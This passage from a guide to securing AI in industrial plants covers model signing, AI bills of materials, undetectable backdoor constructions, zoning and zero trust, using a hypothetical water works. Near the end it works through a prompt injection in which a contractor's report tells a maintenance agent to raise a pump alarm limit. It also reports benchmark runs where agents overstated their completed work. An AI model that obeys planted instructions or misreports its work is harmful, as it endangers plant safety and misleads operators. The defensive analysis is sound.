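A signature lets the recipient detect tampering and impersonation, provided it covers every file and the recipient knows whose signature to expect. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The process has four steps.

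1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file in the package, including the weights and configuration.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called the manifest and signs the whole list with the publisher's private key.
3. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest. If anything differs, it should refuse to load the model.

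Signing the whole package matters because small files can change a model's output as much as the weights can. The chlorine model, for instance, might divide each flow reading by a constant in its configuration file. Altering that constant would change every dose without changing the weights.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a public signing service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore issues a certificate tied to the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log. The recipient still has to specify which signer to expect. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it in their own name, and a program that accepted any valid signature would have loaded it.

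Staff at the water works could use a server outside the control network to verify the device maker's signature on an update, then test the update and sign it again with the plant's own key. The pump monitor would accept only files with the second signature, so an update could not reach the pump without the plant's approval. This requires a device that can check signatures and a maker willing to let the customer control the key.

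A file with a valid signature can still be faulty or tampered with. CISA's guide to zero trust notes that attackers have compromised trusted vendors' software updates. If an intruder alters a model before the vendor signs it, the altered model gets a genuine signature. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature. The plant therefore needs its own list of currently approved versions.

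### What a bill of materials for AI adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When someone discloses a flaw in a software library, an operator can search its SBOMs to find which products contain that library. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued with agencies in several countries, sets out what every SBOM should contain. For an AI system, the components also include models and datasets.

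The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies outlined an AI version of the software bill of materials (SBOM) in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The following May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on 50 minimum elements, grouped in seven clusters, to supplement the ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the list, when and with which tool; a signature |
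| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows between them, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, parent model, training method, known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, processing steps, mean and range |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
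| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime, response time |

The record of parent models would help the water works most with its pump monitor. If a scanner flagged the research group's original model, staff could use the record to discover that their device contains a model derived from it. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that other developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones. Of these, 24 came from one text classifier, and some had kept its unsafe file format.

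The statistical description of the dataset also helps engineers check whether a model suits their plant before they install it. If the training data for a purchased dosing model had a maximum turbidity of 2 units and the local river reaches 5 after heavy rain, the model would have to work outside the range it was trained on.

The list is voluntary, and a supplier can fill in several elements with only a link to its own documentation. The working group considered including a system's degree of autonomy but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may handle it differently. This is a serious omission for a plant, which has to add the model's level of authority to its own records. The group warns that the list improves security only when an organisation connects it to tools that track vulnerabilities.

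### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Signatures and bills of materials establish where a model came from and whether it has changed since, but not how it behaves. If the integrator planted a backdoor in the pump monitor before signing it, the monitor would still pass every check described so far.

One might hope to find the backdoor by examining the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases nobody can. They consider a classifier that gives one of two answers, written +1 and −1, which for the pump monitor could mean "sound" and "worn". A malicious trainer delivers a classifier g and keeps a secret key. With the key, he can take any input x and compute a slightly different input x′ for which

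g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish g from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The first construction works on any model and relies on digital signatures. Roughly, the altered model checks whether the least significant digits of an input contain a signature that only the key-holder could have produced. If they do, the model reverses its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ, and cryptographers believe that is infeasible for a sound signature scheme. The two models have practically the same test accuracy.

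Reading the model's code could reveal the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws random numbers, uses them to transform the inputs and trains a simple model on the result. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a special distribution. To tell that distribution from the normal one, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

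The result showing that a backdoor can escape full inspection therefore covers only a few simple learning methods, not the deep networks in most current products. It shows that such backdoors can exist, not that anyone has used them. The attacker also needs a way to alter the model's inputs while the plant is running. For the signature method, plant data may be too small to hold a signature. Common digital signatures take several hundred bits, but the chlorine model reads only three 16-bit numbers a minute, or 48 bits. The vibration monitor reads thousands of numbers a second, which is more than enough. A simpler backdoor, triggered by one fixed combination of readings, would fit either model.

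Cruder backdoors are also easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues say that statistical methods for detecting poisoned training data would probably expose a backdoor planted by poisoning, and Protect AI's scanning service flags some backdoors built into a model's structure. Detection researchers have been competing with researchers who design new backdoors, and a clean scan means only that the scanner found nothing it was built to detect.

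Since detection may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The buyer could train the model a little further, but their signature-based backdoor can survive this. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened simpler backdoors in language models. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the trigger if the buyer knows how large the trigger might be, but an attacker who expects the noise can choose a larger one. The buyer could also supply the random numbers used in training and require cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This proof takes much more computation than the training, and it suits only suppliers who provide computing power without designing the model. For most plants, the practical course is to assume that a bought-in model may contain a backdoor and to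 limit what it can control.

### Why retraining is not a patch

After a patch to conventional software, engineers test the affected functions and a selection of others. Retraining a model can change answers they have already approved, so it needs broader tests.

A better average score is not enough, because a retrained model can fail in situations that the old one handled correctly. In a hypothetical case, engineers test the old chlorine model on 10,000 recorded situations and judge 200 of its doses to be wrong. After retraining, only 150 doses are wrong, but 90 of those are in situations that the old model handled correctly. Operators who had learned when to distrust the old model have to learn again, and some of the new errors may be more dangerous than the ones they replaced.

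Engineers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and examine every answer that has become worse. They should also ask whether the fault needs retraining. If the model gives poor doses only when turbidity exceeds the highest level in its training data, a rule that hands control to an operator above that level is easier to test than a retrained model and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The software that runs the model still needs ordinary patches. After each patch, engineers should rerun a fixed set of inputs to confirm that the doses have not changed.

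### Taking a retrained dosing model into service

The plant can handle all this through its management of change procedure. Suppose developers have retrained the chlorine model in its second year, when it writes the dose setpoint. CISA recommends testing AI first on equipment built for the purpose, starting with simple simulations and moving on to realistic systems that include real hardware. A good test bench for this model would connect a spare PLC to a simulated contact tank, where each dose affects the chlorine residual half an hour later.

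The simulated tank can reveal faults that recorded data would hide. Assume that flow and turbidity are steady, and that each model then calculates the dose in milligrams per litre as

dose = 2.0 + k × (0.8 − residual)

The old model has learned k = 0.5 and the new one k = 1.5, so the new one reacts three times as strongly. The chlorine demand then rises from 1.2 to 1.3, which lowers the residual to 0.70. Half an hour after each dose, the residual equals that dose minus 1.3.

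| Hours after the first low reading | Residual with the old model | Residual with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

With the old model, the residual settles slightly below the target. The new one overcorrects more each time, and after three hours the residual drops below 0.2 and the safety system shuts the plant's outlet. Every dose was between 1.3 and 2.6, well inside the range the PLC accepts.

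After the bench tests, the new model runs in shadow mode, receiving live readings and recording its proposals while the old model stays in control. This exposes the new model to missing readings, odd combinations of inputs and changes in the river that no simulation included. The shadow run should last long enough to cover the plant's main operating conditions, because a trial in July reveals little about how the model will perform in January.

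But shadow running would not have caught the overcorrection. The new model would have received the steady residuals produced by the old model's doses, and in this example the two models' proposals would never have differed by more than 0.1. A shadow trial shows what a model would propose, but not what would happen if the plant followed its proposals. Any model whose outputs affect its later inputs also needs a closed-loop test.

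Reviewers then decide whether to approve the change. They need to see the reason for retraining, the version of the training data, the cases where the model became worse, the results of both trials and the hash of the file that engineers tested. If the plant retrains often, a full review each time may be impractical. Reviewers could approve a standard set of tests in advance for routine retraining on new data, and keep the full procedure for changes that add an input, use a new type of model or give the model more authority over the process.

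A staged release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. For the first few weeks, the PLC might accept the new model's doses only if they are between 1.8 and 2.2 and an operator is on duty. With a demand of 1.3, the residual would then stay between 0.5 and 0.9. If the model overcorrected, the operator would see a regular swing on the screen, and no one would be endangered.

The plant also has to be able to return to the previous model. Staff should keep that model together with its configuration and the software it ran on, and practise restoring them. Rollback does not affect water already in the contact tank, so the effects of the last bad dose continue for another half hour. The old model may no longer work if the plant has since replaced its turbidity meter, because it may misinterpret the new meter's readings. Operators would then have to set the dose themselves. CISA advises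 deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before the plant returns to a system without AI.

### What to put in the vendor's contract

The water works can carry out these steps only if its suppliers allow it. An operator may not know that a product contains AI, and CISA warns that undisclosed features could open external connections or alter normal engineering procedures. It advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to describe AI features explicitly, provide an SBOM, and state where the models are hosted. Vendors should also report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even when no conventional security flaw is involved.

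CISA suggests asking whether the product can work on site or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Running it on site reduces the number of routes into the plant, and where the model runs also determines who controls updates. If the pump monitor sends its readings to a model on the vendor's server, the vendor can replace that model overnight. The water works has no file to hash, no old version to restore and possibly no notice of the change. Where a plant accepts such a service, the contract should at least require notice of each new version and continued access to the previous one for a fixed period.

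The contract should also specify when AI features can be switched off and, as CISA recommends, give the operator control of the switch. Staff should test what the product does with its AI switched off before they rely on it. A pump monitor, for example, might still raise an alarm at a fixed vibration level, or it might raise none. A small utility may have little power to demand such terms from a large vendor, but it can still keep any feature it cannot switch off disconnected from anything that controls the process.

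## Network zones and per-request access around a model

Plant operators who cannot rule out a backdoor in a model can still restrict what the model's computer can reach. They do this by dividing the network into zones and, increasingly, by checking individual requests to read or change data. Operators have divided plant networks for decades, but request checks come from office IT and need more adaptation.

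### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, defines the usual terms for dividing a network. A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled channel between two zones. Zones don't have to match Purdue levels, so two level 1 controllers may belong to different zones. The standard calls for separate zones for business systems and for safety equipment. It also recommends them for wireless devices and for equipment that connects only temporarily, such as a contractor's laptop.

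After a risk assessment, the operator assigns each zone and conduit a target security level, which describes the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Protects against | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | An engineer plugs a laptop into the wrong network |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills | Someone tries default passwords found online |
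| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | A criminal group knows how to reprogram the PLC |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation | A state-backed team prepares for months |

The standard distinguishes this target from the level a product can support and the level the installed system achieves. An old PLC that cannot check passwords might support only level 1, but the operator can aim for level 3 by adding protection around it, such as a firewall on the conduit and a locked cabinet. Engineers can also set a separate level for each of seven groups of requirements, including authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow. The chlorine zone at the water works might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality.

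None of these levels measures whether a component gives correct answers. A server could meet every level 3 requirement while running a model that proposes the wrong dose.

Many plants lack even basic zoning. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that attacks hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from the rest of the network. Such plants would gain more from a firewall and new passwords than from any of the finer controls below.

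### Three places for the dosing model

Suppose an intruder takes over the chlorine model and its server in the second year of the example, when the model writes the dose setpoint. The intruder's reach depends on which network zone the server is in.

| Location of the model | What the intruder can reach | Main drawback for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone, beside the PLC | The dose setpoint; other controllers in the zone; the HMI and possibly the historian | One compromised server exposes the whole zone |
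| Buffer zone between plant and office | The dose setpoint; copies of plant data; other servers in the buffer zone | Dosing depends on the link into the plant |
| Vendor's cloud | The dose setpoint; exported plant data, perhaps including other customers' | Dosing depends on the vendor and the internet |

The attacker can change the dose in all three cases, because the model needs that access to do its job. The model's location determines what else he can reach. In the control zone, this may be a great deal. Without authentication, the PLC that runs the filter pumps would accept his commands, just like the one that runs the chlorine pump.

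In a buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), every connection from the plant or the office ends on a server inside the zone, so no traffic passes straight through. A model placed here has no direct route to the other PLCs. But the buffer zone often also contains the jump host, a hardened computer through which remote engineers log in to the plant. CISA strongly recommends using a jump host. An intruder who moved from the model's server to the jump host would be on the route to every controller, so the plant needs a firewall between those two machines.

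Hosting the model in the cloud puts it farthest from the PLCs, but a single breach at the vendor could affect dosing at many utilities on the same day. CISA advises plants to design each zone so that its critical functions rely as little as possible on outside networks. The chlorine PLC therefore has to be able to run without the model whenever the connection fails.

A reasonable compromise is to give the model its own small zone inside the plant, with one conduit to the historian and another to the chlorine PLC. Engineers call dividing a network this finely "microsegmentation". Dosing then does not depend on the internet or the office network, but the plant's staff have to maintain the server and bring in each new version of the model.

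### Pushing data out of the plant

A model outside the control zone needs plant readings. Plants mostly push data out, as CISA notes, so that the model never has to connect to the historian. An export service inside the plant opens the connection and sends the latest readings, and the firewall rejects any connection that starts outside.

When the plant pushes data to a server, the plant opens the connection, but data can then flow both ways. The receiving server has to send acknowledgements, and an intruder who controls it could send a malformed reply that exploits a flaw in the export software. A data diode prevents this. In a common design, the plant side has a light source, the other side has a light sensor, and a single optical fibre joins them. No change of settings can make data flow back to the plant, because the receiving side has no hardware to send it.

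Many ordinary network protocols fail over a one-way link because they wait for acknowledgements. Diode makers therefore put a relay computer at each end. The inner relay, in the plant, acknowledges the historian's messages, and the outer relay passes them on to the model. The plant side cannot detect messages lost on the fibre, so the inner relay can send each reading more than once, and sequence numbers let the outer relay detect gaps. A diode does not protect readings after they leave the plant, and it does not filter out false ones.

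A message broker is a more flexible option. It receives messages under named topics and forwards them to the programs that subscribe to each topic. The export service could publish turbidity readings to a broker server in the buffer zone and the model could receive them there, so the two programs would never connect to each other. MQTT is a widely used protocol for brokers.

Brokers can restrict who publishes or reads each topic, but they do not make data flow one way. If a program in the plant subscribes to a topic that carries doses, commands enter through a connection that the plant opened, so a firewall that blocks all incoming connections will not stop them. An intruder who controls the broker can also alter readings on their way to the model and doses on their way back, unless the senders sign their messages and the recipients check the signatures.

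### When the model needs a path back

A diode suits a model that only gives advice. At the water works, the HMI is inside the control network, so a model on the far side of a diode cannot send its proposals there. The control room would need a separate screen on the outside network, and the operator would read the proposed dose from it and type it into the HMI. Operators won't copy a proposal by hand every minute, so they would probably enter a new dose a few times a shift. This is slow, but an intruder on the model's server could affect the water only by misleading the operator.

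An outward link alone is not enough once the model writes the setpoint. The water works could move the model to the plant side and keep the diode for exporting readings and logs. Developers outside would retrain the model on the exported data, and staff would carry each new version into the plant on removable media. CISA considers such media a significant route of attack on isolated plants and recommends encrypting their data, verifying signatures, restricting who may use them and auditing their use.

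The alternative is a second channel that leads into the plant and carries only the dose. A gateway at the boundary would read the number in each message, discard everything else and write a new message for the PLC. A dose from 1.0 to 3.5 milligrams per litre in steps of 0.01 can take 251 values, so the channel would carry about 8 bits a minute. An intruder could hardly send a program through it, but could still send the most harmful of the 251 doses.

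### One write request, step by step

Devices inside a network zone usually accept each other's commands without further checks, and zero trust addresses this weakness. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) calls such an area an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport terminal, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as trusted. It recommends keeping these areas as small as possible by placing access checks closer to whatever needs protection.

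The checkpoint has three logical parts, which one product may combine. The policy engine decides whether to grant access and logs the decision. It bases the decision on access rules, identity records, the condition of the computer making the request and reports of current threats. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any temporary credential. The policy enforcement point is the gate the data passes through. These parts communicate over a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries readings and commands.

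The old chlorine PLC cannot run any of this software, so the water works installs a gateway directly in front of it as the enforcement point. It wires the PLC so that network commands can arrive only through the gateway. A dose change could then work as follows.

1. The model's program contacts the gateway, presents a certificate that no other program shares, and requests permission to write one tag, the chlorine dose setpoint.
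2. The gateway forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
3. The engine checks that the certificate is valid, that the server is running the approved version of the model, and that the rules allow this identity to write this tag. It also checks that the dosing system is in automatic mode.
4. If every check succeeds, the administrator opens a session of one hour and sends the gateway the conditions for it.
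5. The model sends a dose of 2.03. The gateway tests the value against the conditions, translates the command into the PLC's protocol and writes it to the tag.
6. The engine continues to evaluate the session. If the server's software changes or staff report an intrusion, the administrator closes the connection through the gateway.

NIST allows access to be granted for a whole session, so the policy engine need not repeat every check each minute. Its publication deals mostly with who may reach which resource. CISA lists read and write permissions for individual tags as a use of microsegmentation. Setting a condition on a tag's value also requires the gateway to interpret the command. Standard IT security tools often cannot interpret these commands because they are incompatible with OT protocols.

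Suppose the gateway accepts one dose a minute, between 1.5 and 3.0, and allows a change of at most 0.05 from the previous dose. The last accepted dose was 2.00.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a dose of 2.03 | Accepted | It meets every condition |
| The model writes a dose of 2.40 | Rejected | The change is too large |
| The model writes a filter pump's speed | Rejected | The identity has no permission for that tag |
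| Another program on the server writes a dose of 2.03 | Rejected | The program lacks the model's certificate |
| The model lowers the dose by 0.05 a minute until it reaches 1.50 | Accepted | Each step meets every condition |

The gradual reduction takes ten minutes. With a chlorine demand of 1.2, it would eventually lower the residual from 0.8 to 0.3. A residual of 0.3 gives poor protection but is above the level at which the safety system acts. The rate condition gives the operator time to notice the falling dose, but it does not prevent the harm.

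A separate identity for the model helps only if other software cannot use it. If the model ran under the historian's account, an intruder in either program would have the permissions of both. NIST describes running an approved application in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, while the enforcement point refuses requests from every other program. This gives less protection against an intruder with full control of the server. Special hardware can stop the intruder from copying the certificate's private key, but not from sending requests with it while controlling the machine.

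Where gateways for individual devices are impractical, NIST suggests one gateway for a whole group. The water works could put one at the edge of the control zone. A shared gateway would be cheaper, but it might not protect each PLC separately, and users it admitted might see equipment they had no right to use.

### Fitting the checks to a plant

CISA's 2026 guide to zero trust adapts this scheme to plants. Offices often keep all their accounts in one directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory. The guide advises plants not to connect their identity system directly to the office one and, if they use Active Directory, to keep theirs entirely separate. It cites the hacking group Volt Typhoon, which can keep access to office networks by stealing Active Directory credentials. If the plant shared those accounts, the same credentials would let the group into the plant's systems too. A dosing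 model in the cloud or on the office network therefore needs a separate plant account, which the plant's own staff issue and can cancel.

CISA describes emergency access as non-negotiable, and the guide calls for documented procedures and, where needed, break-glass accounts. These accounts bypass the normal checks, expire soon and leave a detailed record. The chlorine model does not need one, because an operator can set the dose if the model loses access.

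If the policy engine fails, the gateway should refuse to open new sessions for the model. Otherwise, an intruder could remove the checks by crashing the engine. A session that is already open can continue until it expires, so a short failure need not interrupt dosing. Longer sessions make the plant more tolerant of such failures, but they also give an intruder more time if nobody can close the session.

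Devices that cannot check identities need protection around them, known as compensating controls. CISA lists broad permissions by job role, network segmentation, monitoring over a separate network and physical safeguards. Multifactor authentication may be feasible only at the jump host. Gateways can also carry old protocols through an encrypted tunnel. According to the guide, signing is generally safer than full encryption because unencrypted messages remain readable after a certificate expires, so operations can continue. That advantage disappears if the gateway rejects every message with an expired signature. The water works could accept losing the model's dose messages this way, but not an alarm.

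Access rules also require an inventory of what is on the network. To avoid disrupting old equipment, plants generally rely on passive discovery, in which software analyses a copy of the network traffic. CISA warns that such tools may give only partial results in isolated parts of the network and may fail to interpret a vendor's own protocol. The tools can also show that a server writes to the chlorine PLC once a minute, but they are unlikely to show that a learned model calculates the values, so staff have to add that information themselves.

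In some ways, the model is easier to bring under zero trust than the equipment around it. It usually runs on a modern server that can hold a certificate, keep logs and accept updates. It also makes the same few requests all day, while an engineer at a workstation may need to reach many controllers at unpredictable times.

In October 2026, the US National Security Agency issued guidance titled *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. MeriTalk reports that the agency applies continuous verification to users, devices, workflows and communications. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency warns that AI in OT creates new attack surfaces. Both accounts describe the agency's principles but not its techniques. Verifying a workflow could involve more than checking an identity. For example, the gateway at the water works might accept a dose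 only if the model had received fresh readings in the previous minute. A draft revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) adds guidelines on applying zero trust, with comments due by 30 November.

Plants can introduce the checks gradually. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of the identity-software company Ping Identity suggests running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first. At the water works, this would show which legitimate requests the new rules would block. Chin also recommends registering contractors locally in advance, so that they can still log in when a site loses its outside connection. In the same article, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warns against automatic remediation because it could interrupt a supply of clean water. Both work for vendors of such products,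 but their advice is cautious. The water works can probably close the model's session automatically and safely if the PLC can carry on without it, but disconnecting the PLC automatically would be far riskier.

Checks also add delay. CISA warns that encryption could disrupt time-sensitive processes but gives no figures. SERDP-ESTCP, which runs research programmes for the US defence department, describes a project to demonstrate zero trust on microgrids (small local power grids) and evaluate the ratio of costs to benefits.

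If each check takes 50 milliseconds, the delay is less than 0.1 per cent of the one-minute interval between the model's writes, and the water then spends half an hour in the tank. A PLC that repeats its program every 10 milliseconds would lose five cycles waiting for the same check. Plants can therefore check setpoint changes without slowing the fast loops below them. Outages may be a bigger problem than delay. A policy engine that works 99.9 per cent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and the operator has to take over whenever the model's session expires during an outage.

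### An authorised wrong command

Most of these controls work as well for a model as for any other program. A firewall or a tag permission does not depend on how a program calculates its output, so it works equally well for a model nobody can fully inspect. It also limits a backdoor to the actions the model was already allowed to take.

These actions can still be harmful. Suppose an intruder freezes the outlet analyser at 0.8 while the flow and turbidity stay steady, and the chlorine demand then rises from 1.2 to 1.7. The model still receives a residual that is on target, so it keeps the dose at 2.0, and the true residual falls to 0.3. The request passes every check at the gateway. Even a safety system with its own working sensor would not act until the residual fell below 0.2.

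Conventional software has the same weakness, as a PID controller connected to the frozen analyser would also leave the dose unchanged. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* makes a similar point about engineering workstations, which engineers need to program controllers. An intruder who takes over a workstation gains a route that the plant deliberately allows. The article recommends testing what happens when an attacker uses an authorised route, when a gateway fails and when a display is misleading.

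If the readings are accurate, a gateway could calculate the correct command from a PID controller's equation and reject any other. It could not check the chlorine model this thoroughly, because the model has no such equation.

The policy engine can also consider past behaviour, but a steady dose of 2.0 would hardly differ from the model's usual requests. NIST's scheme allows other inputs, so the water works could require a second analyser to agree with the first before the model's session continues. But the access system would then depend on another plant instrument, and a fault in that instrument could lock out a model that was working properly.

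## AI agents that read documents and operate plant software

The chlorine model writes one number, so the water works can list everything the model may do. An AI agent chooses among several tools, often based on documents that people outside the plant wrote. Access checks can limit which tools the agent uses, but they cannot identify the source of its reasons for using them.

### What agents do in industry

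*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications on agents built around LLMs and similar models. Three-quarters described systems at the prototype or early validation stage, and only 9.1 per cent offered evidence from deployment. The agents mostly assisted users, monitored equipment or optimised processes. Fewer planned or scheduled production, a common job for older kinds of software agent.

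Some maintenance agents are already in daily use. *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes one that IBM installed at a data centre and built into Maximo, its software for managing equipment. An engineer asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs short Python programs to analyse alerts and past work orders for pumps, chillers and other machines. Site engineers reported diagnosing faults 25 to 40 per cent faster, though IBM's own staff relayed this figure.

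*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a more restricted assistant that GE Vernova, which makes power-plant equipment, installed at two gas power plants. Engineers use it after a trip (an automatic emergency shutdown) to find which conditions in the control program could have caused the trip. Tracing these conditions by hand can take hours. The assistant runs on a single server inside the plant and can read the alarm system and the historian but not write to them.

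The team replayed a trip from October 2025 to show how this works. The assistant traced the shutdown signal back to several possible conditions, including a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate tool then checked the historian and found that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel, who work for the vendor, don't report whether the assistant affected response times or outages, because site rules prevent the plants from exporting usage records.

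Agents also draft controller code. Siemens sells one that writes PLC programs, designs HMI screens and configures devices inside TIA Portal, its engineering software. Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) reports that the agent became generally available on 20 April. Siemens piloted it with more than 100 companies and claims it works two to five times faster than manual methods. The agent checks its output before an engineer reviews it.

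### How often agents complete a task

Independent measurements show worse performance than vendors' figures do. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 maintenance tasks, written with reliability engineers and based on data from chillers and air-handling units. One task is to forecast the energy use of a chiller that was switched off during the period in question, so the right answer is that the data cannot support a forecast.

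Initially, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 65 per cent of the tasks. Letting the specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification then raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 59 to 66 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick also scored the answers, though its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 tasks. The 881 recorded runs included 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. An agent's own report may be wrong, so a plant needs records from the tools themselves.

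Newer models do better on a similar test. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks, such as estimating how long an engine or battery would last. The agents could call 39 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 80.8 per cent of the tasks. Most failures came from calling tools in the wrong order or combining them badly. Success fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find the relevant data themselves.

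A score of 80.8 per cent is good enough for suggestions that an engineer checks, but much less suitable for a chain of unsupervised actions. If a job consists of five such tasks and each succeeds independently, the whole job succeeds about 34 per cent of the time (0.808⁵).

Plants that keep their data on site may have to accept weaker models. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) tested agents on building programs that predict faults and wear in machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. Programs built by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43 per cent less error than a simple baseline, but nearly one in ten did worse than the baseline. Two models small enough to run on a plant's own hardware reduced the error by only 14 and 17 per cent. Sending the data to a stronger model in the cloud would create the outside connections that network zones are meant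 to limit.

### Controller code that runs but does the wrong thing

A program can compile and pass its checks but still operate equipment dangerously. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected LLM-written controller code to a simulated plant. One program commanded a gripper to close, waited for a fixed time and then raised a lift. When the gripper took slightly longer than usual, the lift rose without the workpiece. The commands were in the correct order, but the program didn't check that the gripper was holding the workpiece before raising the lift.

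OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of the easy cases, which involved a single function, but in only 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, where separate jobs shared equipment. Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. In 37 per cent of the cases where GPT-5.5's program passed a basic check of its format and connections, it still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

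Task length matters as well as coordination. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of eight models, 87 per cent of programs behaved correctly for tasks of up to 20 lines, compared with 49 per cent for tasks of more than 80 lines.

Asking an LLM to write the checks too does not reliably help. In one PLCWorld task, a machine had to release a part before the receiving device could confirm that it had arrived. One system generated both the program and the properties used to verify it, and got this order backwards in both. The program passed verification and then waited forever for a confirmation that could not come. Engineers should write the acceptance tests independently of the agent and run them against a simulated plant, as the water works did with its retrained dosing model.

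### A valid identity with someone else's aim

The failures described so far are mistakes, but a language model can also fail because someone has written text to mislead it. Suppose the water works adds a maintenance agent to its office network. The agent can read contractors' reports and suppliers' manuals, create work orders and, through a gateway, change the alarm limit on a pump's vibration monitor.

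A technician asks an AI agent to summarise the week's reports. One report comes from a contractor whose email account an intruder controls. It contains an instruction for any software that reads it to raise the vibration alarm limit on pump 3 from 7 to 11 millimetres per second. If the agent follows the instruction, it sends a properly formed request under its own certificate. The policy engine confirms that the agent is genuine and may change this limit, so the enforcement point lets the request through. The pump's bearing can then wear much further before anyone hears an alarm.

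This is prompt injection, and it is hard to stop with zero trust because every fact the system checks is true. An unfamiliar computer or an odd login time may reveal stolen credentials, but here the request comes from the usual server during working hours. The chlorine model's wrong doses pass the same checks, but false readings can only change a dose, while false text can lead an agent to use any tool it has.

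CISA lists prompt injection among the cyber risks specific to AI in plants. It also suggests building error checks into agents to keep their outputs within expected bounds. A bound of 15 on the alarm limit would not have stopped the change to 11.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

SQL injection is an older attack that looks similar. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the attacker types a piece of it into a form that expects ordinary data. If a web page asks for a pump's number and inserts whatever the user types into a database command, a carefully chosen entry can make the command delete every record.

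Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's entry to the database separately. The database always treats the entry as a value, whatever it contains, because it processes commands and values differently.

Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model receives the developer's instructions, a technician's request and a contractor's report as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the report as data, or train the model to prioritise their instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but the model does not enforce the distinction.

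David C suggests treating a large language model (LLM) as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software. He argues that an LLM will probably always carry some of this risk, so designers should limit the damage a confused model can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

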